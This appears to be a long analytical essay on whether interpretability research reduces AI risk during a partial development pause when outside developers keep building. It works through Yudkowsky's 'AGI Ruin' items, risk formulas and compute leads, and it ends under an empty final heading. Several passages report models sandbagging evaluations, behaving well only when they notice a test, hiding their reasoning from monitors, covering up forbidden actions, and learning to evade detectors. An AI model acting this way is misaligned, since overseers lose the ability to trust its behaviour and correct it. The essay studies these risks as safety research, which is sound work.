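# Secret AI development during a partial pause, and what it does to the value of interpretability

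## The argument and the terms it needs

Some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer would have the leading developers stop or slow development and use the time to study how their own models work. This kind of study is usually called interpretability. One objection is that understanding a model protects people only from that model. If a pause binds only some of the capable developers, the others can still build a dangerous system, whatever the paused developers have learned about their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made this point with an example in which one laboratory stops and another builds.

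The objection is hard to fault logically. Its effect on the value of interpretability is less obvious, because that depends on how dangerous the outsiders' systems are and whether knowledge gained inside the pause ever reaches them. People who agree on the logic can still disagree widely about both.

### Interpretability and unaligned systems

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Engineers don't set the weights by hand. They use a training procedure that runs the network on an immense number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The resulting program works, but the engineers cannot tell why by reading its weights.

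Interpretability is research that explains what a trained AI model is computing by examining its internal workings. One common method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activity of a single layer to find out whether certain information is present there. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many separate features, each ideally a recognisable concept. Researchers then try to trace how features combine into a circuit that produces some behaviour, and they test their account by altering a component and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They need this test because a layer can contain information that the model doesn't use.

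This effort is needed because an AI system may be unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training can produce such a system. The developer may reward a poor stand-in for the real aim, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training data but departs from the developer's intention in new circumstances. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

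Behavioural tests can miss an unaligned system, since a model may perform below its real ability during evaluation or behave well only in situations it was trained on. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. An inspector who could read the model's internal activity would have evidence that is missing from both its answers and its written reasoning.

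Nobody has a complete account of how a frontier model works, and two prominent industrial teams no longer make one their main aim. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks to work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. "Perfect interpretability" is therefore a generous hypothetical, but it is worth granting because the objection holds even then. A developer who discovers that its model is unaligned still has to fix the model or refuse to run it.

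### What a frontier model takes to build, and what a pause would restrict

To build a dangerous system, an outsider mainly needs compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the compute used to train frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

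All these chips need buildings and electricity. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists has the computing power of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, a standard unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. It draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. A single developer's needs also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show its total capacity rising from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

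The remaining ingredients are data, specialised researchers and methods, which are much harder for an outsider to count. Methods also spread between developers. A follower can train its own "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot make the student better than its teacher, but it lets a follower close part of the gap with few resources, even when the leader keeps its weights secret.

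Most designs for a pause restrict compute because it is the input regulators can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes options ranging from slowing large training runs to stopping them, so that there is time for technical safety work and for society to adjust. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a ceiling on the size of a training run. It mentions two figures that regulatory proposals often use, 10^25 operations for a run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. It would take 58 days to match the largest run Epoch AI lists, which is fifty times the ceiling.

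A fixed compute ceiling becomes less restrictive over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let the same chips produce a more capable model. If these methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a run just under the ceiling would produce a model that once required eight times as much compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel regularly revise the ceiling, using broad tests of capability to decide how far to move it. Some designs also restrict research itself, which is harder to inspect than a data center. Interpretability research could continue under most of these schemes, which are partly meant to give it time.

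### Four kinds of non-participant

In this report, a participant is a company or state that has agreed to pause or slow AI development and keeps to that agreement. Any other AI developer is a non-participant. A partial pause is a halt that binds only some capable developers. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), names two threats from non-participants: countries outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects in countries inside it. Two further cases need separate treatment because the remedies differ.

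A state that never signed the pause agreement breaks no promise by developing AI, and inspectors have no right to enter its data centres. It may build openly, in which case the participants know roughly what to expect and have to persuade it, keep chips from it, or threaten it. Better detection adds little if nobody is prepared to act on the results.

If a signatory cheats, the outcome depends almost entirely on verification, which means checking that parties to an agreement do what they promised. The cheating signatory runs a covert project, which is AI development that its owner hides from other states, inspectors or the public. It has a government's resources, and it knows the inspection rules because it helped write them. But it must also hide its chips, power supply and staff, which may limit it to a smaller project than an open rival could run.

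A company can also hide work from its own government, which may then give its treaty partners a false assurance in good faith. This is plausible because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard their most advanced models, and least of all about systems that a company uses only internally. But a company lacks a state's power to silence employees or disguise a power station, and a government that wants to find out can send investigators.

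Another category is the follower that trains openly. It may be a company that the pause never covered or a laboratory in a state that did not sign, so the categories overlap. This category differs in that nobody needs to discover the follower. The important quantity is the lead, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leading developer's current level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and learns from both the leader and its own research. In the model, when the leader halts, the follower still catches up, but it takes twelve months instead of six because there is less and less left to copy.

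### How much risk interpretability can remove

A small calculation makes the objection precise. Let a be the probability that a participant's system causes a catastrophe, and b the probability that a non-participant's system does. If the two are independent, people escape only when both possibilities fail to happen, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). So:

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a = 20% and b = 15%, numbers chosen purely for illustration, the total is 32%. Perfect interpretability, generously assumed to reduce a to zero, would lower the total to 15%, removing more than half of the danger. If a stays at 20% but b rises to 60%, the total is 68%, and perfect interpretability lowers it only to 60%. The participants do the same work with the same success in both cases, but the gain falls from 17 percentage points to 8.

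In general the gain is a(1 − b), because making the participants' systems safe helps only if no outsider causes the catastrophe instead. Whether interpretability is worth little therefore depends on the size of b, and partly on how the gain is measured. In both examples the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by a quarter, but this is 17 points in the first (from 68% to 85%) and 8 points in the second (from 32% to 40%). Even a gain of 8 points is not small. For someone choosing where to put the next year of effort, however, it matters that cutting b from 60% to 40% in the second example, with a unchanged, would add 16 points, twice as much as perfect interpretability.

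Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably wrong. Developers use similar methods, so their systems may fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case where a participant's system goes wrong only in futures where the outsider's does too, the total risk in the second example is 60% with or without interpretability on the participants' side. If the two catastrophes never coincide, interpretability reduces the total by the full 20 points.

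The bigger simplification is to hold b fixed while a falls. Interpretability takes time, and a follower uses that time. Starting from a total of 32%, a pause that eliminates a does net harm if it lets b climb from 15% to above 32%. In Gan's model, a safety measure backfires this way. If one ignores the follower, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the catastrophe probability on the leader's own path from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the process, when systems are already very capable, and the less careful follower catches up. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the model's percentages are not forecasts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

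Interpretability might also lower b, which is the chance that a non-participant builds a sufficiently powerful system multiplied by the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. For example, a b of 60% could be 80% times 75%. If outsiders adopted the participants' methods and halved the second factor, b would fall to 30%. If a were zero, the total would also be 30%, down from 68% at the outset. Gan's model has a similar result. In one version, where both countries carry development through to the end, the global probability is 90% when the follower relies on its own safety research and 35% when it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Those figures cover safety knowledge in general, not just interpretability. A detailed map of one company's model may be of little use to another company, but a tool for making such maps could be very useful if the second company is willing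 to spend time on it. A covert project in a hurry may be unwilling to spend that time.

The participants could also finish their work, build a powerful system they understand, and use it to protect everyone against the rest. Gan's results depend heavily on whether this succeeds. When the leader alone pauses for twelve months and safety research continues throughout, the probability of catastrophe is 29% if the first country to complete its development thereby ends the danger from the other, and 94% if it does not.

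Much therefore depends on the size of b, which the formula does not give. Weapons programmes, proposed treaties and detailed scenarios offer some evidence about it. How strong is the incentive to defect (to continue restricted development while others hold back)? How likely are the participants to detect a defector, and would they do so early enough to act? How far could a hidden project get with the chips and people it can conceal? Would anything the participants learned about their own models reach that project in time, and in a form its staff would take the time to use?

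## Yudkowsky's example of one laboratory that stops and another that builds

The example comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which argues in 43 numbered items that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is on course to kill everyone. AGI is, roughly, an AI system at least as capable as people in all areas. In item 26, on interpretability, researchers have learned to read a model that is still too weak to kill anyone. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finds that its model is planning to kill people and refuses to run it. Two years later Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a laboratory of the company now called Meta, destroys the world. Yudkowsky writes that reading the model would only lead to people "dying with more dignity".

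In item 4 of the list, Yudkowsky uses FAIR as an example of a developer with many researchers and a lot of compute whose leaders openly disdain talk of AGI safety. FAIR trails the leading laboratory and trains in the open, so the example doesn't involve secrecy or cheating.

In a group discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that "dignity" leaves people better placed to exploit an unforeseen breakthrough, and that a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately.

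### Others will build, and a warning is not a design

Item 26 contains two claims. The first is that other developers will build a dangerous system whatever DeepMind does. The second is that knowing a medium-strength model is planning to kill people does not show anyone how to build a strong model that isn't planning to.

The pessimistic conclusion depends both on DeepMind being unable to turn its finding into a strong and safe system within the two years and on someone else continuing to build. If DeepMind could finish such a system in time, it might use it to protect people from FAIR's. If nobody else were building, DeepMind could take as long as it liked over the engineering, and the warning would have been very valuable.

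In the earlier formula, DeepMind's refusal reduces a, the risk from its own system, to zero and leaves b, the risk from FAIR's, unchanged. Yudkowsky's list treats b as close to certain. If both are 95%, removing a lowers the total risk from 99.75% to 95%, which is less than five percentage points. The argument in item 26 depends mostly on this very high b, which comes from the rest of the list.

The engineering claim doesn't rest only on the difference between diagnosis and cure. The obvious next step for a laboratory with a good detector of dangerous plans is to penalise the model during training whenever the detector fires. Item 27 warns that this partly selects for models that don't have such plans and partly for models whose plans the detector can't see, so a detector that stops firing could mean either.

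Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team commented anonymously on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). All four written comments on item 26 begin with "Mostly agree". One adds that the main hope is to use interpretability earlier, to oversee training, so that researchers never end up with the model that plans to kill people. That hope depends on item 27 being wrong or at least exaggerated. Comments on item 27 range from full agreement to doubt about how much of a problem it is in practice, and the team listed it as something to investigate by experiment.

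### What items 4 to 7 contribute

Four earlier items explain why Yudkowsky expects FAIR to catch up and why he thinks DeepMind can't prevent it.

In item 4, Yudkowsky describes the time limit. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing methods, so weaker and weaker developers become able to destroy the world. He says five others will be able to do so two years after the leader can. If all the powerful developers refrain together, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.

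In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that DeepMind can't solve this problem by building a weaker system. His example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop FAIR from destroying the world six months later.

In item 6, Yudkowsky introduces the "pivotal act", a very large task done with an aligned AI system that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He gives it as a mild overestimate of the power the real task would require, not as a recommendation. In item 7, he says that no weak pivotal act exists, because a system strong enough to stop every rival is too strong to be harmless by default.

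The story in item 26 needs little of this. It needs only one part of item 4, that another capable developer carries on, which is a much weaker premise than the impossibility of worldwide restraint. Item 5 only rules out settling for a weaker system. The world's destruction in the story doesn't depend on items 6 and 7. They support the verdict that DeepMind's finding is nearly useless, because they rule out what DeepMind might do with it. If human institutions could stop FAIR, or if a limited and well-understood AI system could help them do it, DeepMind would have two years to act and a very good reason to give for stopping FAIR.

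The DeepMind team disagreed with Yudkowsky on this point, and item 6 was among those that drew the most disagreement. The team accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a few people must do it through a single unilateral act. One member expected most of the world to support not building such a system, and only a small group to want to build it. Another, commenting on item 4, thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the danger or gain time. These are the opinions of eight people at the laboratory that stops in the example, so they are weak evidence of how FAIR would behave. The disagreement is over whether cooperation is so hard that only a powerful new technology could secure it. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that no handful of projects, or of governments unwilling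 to start a nuclear war, could stop the next developer for long.

The example assumes that FAIR's system will be unaligned too, which none of the four items establishes. Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone has shown this to be the likely outcome. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours, Shah said there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, only suggestive ones, which he finds sufficient to justify a large effort against it. On that view, b might be well below 95%, and DeepMind's refusal would be worth correspondingly more. Shah did not take on Yudkowsky's case as a whole, explaining that it is a very deep worldview in which objections to one part can usually be answered from another.

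### Segerie's critique of interpretability

A year after Yudkowsky's list, a longer attack on the field appeared. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through some twenty proposed ways in which interpretability might reduce the risk from AI and found nearly all of them weak. (The writer's surname is Segerie. He later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety.)

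The essay makes the argument about the second laboratory only in a footnote on "weaker difficulties", in words taken from Shah. Shah had written that an audit of a finished model either finds the model fine, in which case the laboratory could have skipped the audit, or finds it deadly, in which case the laboratory doesn't deploy it and someone else destroys the world instead. The same footnote quotes another commenter, Charlie Steiner, who makes what amounts to Yudkowsky's engineering claim. Steiner says a laboratory whose model fails the audit can't just try again, because the next model will fail too unless the laboratory understands what went wrong.

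Charbel-Raphaël argues for coordination on different grounds. He says AI would remain dangerous even if researchers solved interpretability completely, because many routes to catastrophe involve no deceptive AI. He compares this to atomic bombs, which are dangerous even though physicists understand them thoroughly, and to a psychopath, who would still be dangerous if others could read his mind. He concludes that "there is a level of coordination above which we don't die", but that interpretability has no such threshold.

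The contrast is correct for the two ideals it compares, because complete coordination removes both a and b, while complete interpretability on one side removes only a. But a partial pause is by definition below the threshold, and the slogan can't establish how much a moderate amount of coordination is worth compared with a moderate amount of understanding.

He wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities by building a safety culture, then wait "a couple of decades" and reconsider. He also discussed whether interpretability might help bring about a slowdown by exposing a model that seems aligned but is deceptive. He called this a good theory of change, and objected only that there are other ways to show that a model deceives. When he reviewed the essay more than a year later, he still stood by the passage on coordination, but had by then withdrawn another warning, that useful interpretability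 results would be too dangerous to publish.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its applications. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was enough to recommend it, though he agreed that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on it. Charbel-Raphaël had asked for AI that is safe by design, and Ngo answered that safety by design comes from understanding what goes on inside the networks.

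Ngo's reply answers the demand for a detailed plan. It is a much weaker answer to item 26, which is about what happens after the science succeeds. A breakthrough is no use if it arrives after FAIR has built its system, however surprising its applications would have been.

### Whether the argument proves too much

In the comments, Shah raised a different objection, that two of the essay's complaints apply to any technique for building aligned models. These complaints were that interpretability also helps people build more capable models, and that a model trained against a detector may learn to trick it. Shah added that someone hoping for a very long pause should have called the essay "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". The essay's author had already admitted in the essay that a version of his argument applies to alignment in general. He replied to Shah that he did think most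 alignment work was less important than governance, and that he had picked interpretability as a narrower target. He said a pause was his secondary goal, to pursue if alignment made no significant progress.

Shah's objection also applies to the second laboratory, although Shah was not discussing it. If DeepMind had a perfectly reliable off switch, flawless training data, or a computer that nothing could escape from, instead of a perfect reading of its model, FAIR would still build its system two years later. If item 26 shows that interpretability is pointless, it seems to show that every other improvement to DeepMind's own models is pointless too.

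An argument proves too much only if one of its conclusions is clearly false. "All alignment work is worthless" does look false, but it follows only if b is close to 1 and nothing DeepMind learns or does can lower it. Without those assumptions, the argument shows only that work on a developer's own system can't remove the risk from other people's systems. That conclusion isn't absurd, and it applies to off switches as much as to interpretability. Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, holding that the basic danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers, whether or not it escapes anyone's control, and that much alignment work hastens catastrophic capabilities. A reader who agrees with Nielsen would not reject an argument because it counts against alignment work in general.

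Yudkowsky's own version of the argument is narrower, because he dismisses methods that only provide a reason to stop, not those that help build a safe system. He thinks a method that let DeepMind build a strong and safe system would be the most valuable thing in the world, since DeepMind could then perform a pivotal act. The question for interpretability is therefore whether studying a model's internals helps anyone build a better model.

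Shah thought it might. He described his team's interpretability research as mainly a bet on new tools for other alignment techniques. In one of his examples, two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge and can criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. But in the essay's later review, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that he could not name any technique for reverse-engineering networks that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, though he had become more hopeful about tools for steering models from the inside. If such tools mature, the engineering claim weakens, and the example depends entirely on the claim about other developers.

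### Whether the second laboratory would take notice

In item 26, FAIR carries on as though DeepMind had found nothing. When a reader asked Shah why the other developer in his version would go ahead, he said it would do so by accident, while trying the same approach either without the tools or without enough care to use them.

This somewhat weakens the example. If FAIR is using the same approach, DeepMind's finding is strong evidence about FAIR's model too, and FAIR has every reason to want it. If FAIR's approach is very different, the finding is weaker evidence about its model, but it is also less obvious that the model is deadly. Yudkowsky would reject that last point, because he expects almost any sufficiently powerful system built with present methods to be deadly. Either way, the example depends on a laboratory that could learn of the danger and goes ahead regardless.

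A participant in the 2021 discussion asked Yudkowsky why anyone would build an unaligned AGI, since nobody wants one. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would be keen to, because they think it would be exciting or profitable and don't expect it to destroy the world. But those developers would be acting on a mistaken belief, and a model caught planning to kill people would be about the best possible evidence against it. One member of the DeepMind team wrote in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* that conclusive evidence of this kind from an existing prototype would "*massively*" change the situation, both in the laboratories and in world politics.

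Understanding would then lower b as well as a. In the earlier case, if DeepMind's announcement has a one-in-four chance of making the outsider stop for good, that alone would lower b from 60% to 45%.

Shah acknowledged this route in the discussion from which the footnote comes, but he was sceptical because three conditions must all hold. People must be unsure about the danger beforehand, the tools must produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the time gained must change the outcome. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, all three would hold one time in eight. A year later, he thought he had understated the value of audits. Rivals who know that a laboratory inspects its models deeply may worry less about what it will release and feel less need to beat it. In that case, even an audit that finds nothing wrong would be worth doing.

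There are also reasons to expect little from a demonstration. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with much of Yudkowsky's list, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he agrees that a strong consensus about the danger probably won't form until AI systems already pose a serious risk each year. He also thinks governments and companies could easily agree about the danger and still do nothing useful.

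A laboratory, for example, might respond to the alarming result by training the model until the detector no longer flags it, and then releasing it. This would be very tempting commercially, but Item 27 explains why it might be the worst thing to do.

Warnings about AI may also backfire politically. In 2021 somebody suggested to Yudkowsky that public fear of AI might slow everyone down, as public hostility seems to have slowed the genetic modification of humans. He replied that the hostility had driven that research into other countries, and that officials would probably turn a fear of AI into an argument for getting "Our AGI first". Showing that a model is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. A company worried about its staff, customers and regulators may well treat the demonstration as a warning, while a government with a secret programme may treat it as a reason to hurry, or suspect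 a trick.

A finding is probably more persuasive if doubters can check it. FAIR has little reason to trust a rival's announcement that a whole class of models is too dangerous to run, but it would have more reason to believe a test its own engineers could carry out on their own model. In the same discussion, Shah accepted that such tools might spread to every major laboratory, in which case the second developer might discover the danger itself.

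### The two laboratories since 2022, and the gap between them

Both laboratories have changed somewhat since Yudkowsky wrote. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI group in 2023 to become Google DeepMind. It is still at the frontier, but its interpretability team no longer seeks the complete understanding that the example supposes it has, since the pragmatic turn that Nanda and Engels described.

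FAIR has lost ground within Meta. Joelle Pineau, who had led it for two years, announced in the spring of 2025 that she was leaving, and Fortune (2025) reported that many people wondered what was going on there. According to *A Story of Rise and Fall*, Meta then paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a data company, and put its head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation with superintelligence in its name. FAIR continued to publish research. If Yudkowsky were writing today, he would presumably name another developer, perhaps another part of Meta. His argument requires only that some capable developer wouldn't stop, and FAIR's decline doesn't show that no such developer exists.

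The two-year gap is an assumption. Elsewhere in the same list, Yudkowsky says FAIR destroys the world after six months, and in 2021 he spoke of "3 months or 2 years". The six-month gap in Gan's model is also an assumption. A six-month gap would leave DeepMind much less time to turn a warning into a safe design. The second laboratory would also probably have a similar model already, and could look for the same danger before going further.

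Yudkowsky's 2021 account suggests that the two years are better read as the time until the capability reaches somebody who won't stop. He expected DeepMind to reach AGI first and another developer to follow within another year, unless someone stole DeepMind's code and ran it at a larger scale. If the second developer was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. He expected the technology to reach FAIR, hobbyists and rival intelligence agencies only after about two years, and he saw no way for the world to survive at that point. A second or third developer that also held back would therefore not shorten the two years.

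## Anthropic's plan to use a lead over China to finish interpretability

While one laboratory is still studying its model, a second may be building. One response is to keep the second so far behind that the first has time to finish its study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, with China's AI industry as the second laboratory.

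Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of models. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He would bet strongly on the field achieving this within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which may be years before the checkup is ready.

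Amodei proposed gaining time for interpretability through export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. If democratic countries have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they can use part of it to work on interpretability before going further, and still finish ahead. He believed that well-enforced controls could give them a lead of one or two years. Without controls, he expected the US and China to reach very powerful AI at the same time, and he thought their rivalry would then make any slowdown essentially impossible.

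A year later, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted at once against chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres and the copying of American models. The paper's reasons for wanting this lead are mostly about repression, military power and who sets the rules for AI. In its favourable scenario, American companies are still releasing much stronger models in 2028 and their lead is growing, whereas the lead would shrink if the country were using it to make time for interpretability.

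### How much time a lead gives

Suppose the participants stop when the nearest follower is L months behind. At its usual pace, the follower catches up in L months. If something slows it by a factor of k, catching up takes kL months. The participants have until then to learn what they hope to learn.

If the lead is six months and nothing slows the follower, the participants have six months. If chip controls halve the follower's pace, k is 2 and the participants have twelve months. Gan's follower also takes twelve months, even without chip controls, because it slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If the two effects were independent, k would be 4 and the participants would have two years.

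Amodei wants to use only part of the lead. Participants who start L months ahead and want to be R months ahead when they resume can stop for k(L − R) months. For example, they can stop for a year if they start twelve months ahead, want to keep six, and the follower moves at half pace. They can't stop at all if they start five months ahead and want to keep six.

Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping. If the participants work at a fraction f of their normal speed, the follower catches up after L/(1/k − f) months. With a six-month lead (L = 6), k = 2 and f = 1/4, the follower takes 24 months to catch up, and the participants' models make six months of normal progress in that time. With f = 1/2, the follower never catches up, but the participants still reach the dangerous capability, in twice the usual time.

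Amodei made his estimate of 5 to 10 years in April 2025, so 40 to 100 months of it remain in December 2026. The table shows how much of that time different leads would cover if the participants stopped now.

| Lead | Months available at k = 1 | at k = 2 | at k = 3 | k needed for 40 months | k needed for 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 36 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
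| 24 months | 24 | 48 | 72 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

This is somewhat unfair to the plan, because Amodei would stop later, and research done before the stop counts too. If the participants stopped at the end of 2028, 16 to 76 months of research would remain, and a twelve-month lead with k = 2 would cover the optimistic end of that range. A pause might also speed up the research by freeing staff and chips for it. But the participants need some of the time to build a safe system with what they have learned. Waiting until the last moment is also dangerous, because nobody knows in advance which model is the last one that is safe to build.

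### The lead in late 2026 and what erodes it

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and called such estimates uncertain. Two model announcements allow a more concrete comparison. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad), was also strong at this. Z.ai had made its own claims for the model by mid-August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

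Four or five months is therefore a reasonable figure for this one ability. The true lead could be longer, since Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it and has built stronger models since. But Chinese companies may also have models they haven't shown, which would make the lead shorter. Anthropic observes that these companies seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best work private, which will make the lead harder to measure from outside.

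The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis, based on both companies' plans, in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic gives two main reasons why the models are still so close. The first is that Chinese developers get American chips by smuggling them, and also use them remotely in South-East Asian data centres. US export law allows this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The second is that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs.

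The value of k depends heavily on whether this explanation is right. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying, they will slow down sharply once they reach the level at which the participants stopped, because they will have nothing better to copy, but if they rely mainly on talent and their own methods, they will continue at nearly the old pace. Anthropic sells the models being copied and would gain from restrictions on its competitors, so its account deserves some caution. Some Chinese testimony supports it, however, including that of a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut and of executives who named the shortage of chips as a chief constraint.

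The participants can make copying harder by not releasing their models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a halt to general releases. Anthropic's stated purpose was safety, but a halt like this would also protect the lead.

Stolen weights would be much worse than copied outputs. A thief with enough chips to run them would have the model itself, so L would immediately fall to zero. Theft also differs from other cases because the participants' interpretability research on their own model applies directly to the rival's. If they have shown that the model is safe, the stolen copy is equally safe until the thief retrains it. If they have found that it is planning to kill people and have stopped running it, a thief who doesn't know this, or doesn't believe it, may run it anyway, so a laboratory that refuses to run a dangerous model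 should probably consider deleting it.

Open publication erodes the lead more slowly. A published training method helps everyone who reads about it. Anthropic plays this down, arguing that better methods multiply the value of chips without replacing them, and that finding new methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. This is a reason to expect a follower with few chips to discover less, but a weaker reason to expect it to benefit less from methods others have published.

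### What researchers can find inside a model

Amodei gave Anthropic the goal of reaching "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the December 2026 update that announced the team's turn away from full explanation, Lindsey reported that tools that turn internal activity into text were working well enough for Anthropic to base production monitors on them. The team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they still fall short of Amodei's goal.

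One of these instruments is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. The team used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and the team checked its findings by other methods.

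A simpler technique had already improved an earlier audit. Anthropic's standard tests showed a misalignment rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at noticing tests and behaving well in them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may be higher, but without it Anthropic would have had only the 0% score, which was weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

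These successes partly explain why the team changed course. Lindsey says there is a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour, including AI systems attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide at more than one company. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This work is useful now, but it may not be the quickest way to find a method that would determine whether a far more powerful model is safe.

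Interpretability methods can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responding to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that test causes can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would.

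Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued after Amodei's essay appeared that interpretability would not reliably find a deceptive AI. The tools have built-in errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether it is absent or hidden in a part of the model that nobody understands. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doesn't think any current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still favours interpretability as one imperfect check among several, and he doesn't rule out that large numbers of AI researchers might one day find something better.

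The participants would have to use even a reliable scan sparingly. Amodei compares it to a hidden exam. Training a model on the results would spoil the scan, much as Yudkowsky warns in item 27, and even consulting it many times during one training project slowly gives the answers away. The participants therefore can't spend a pause scanning and adjusting the same model until it passes.

### How knowledge inside the pause could protect people from outsiders

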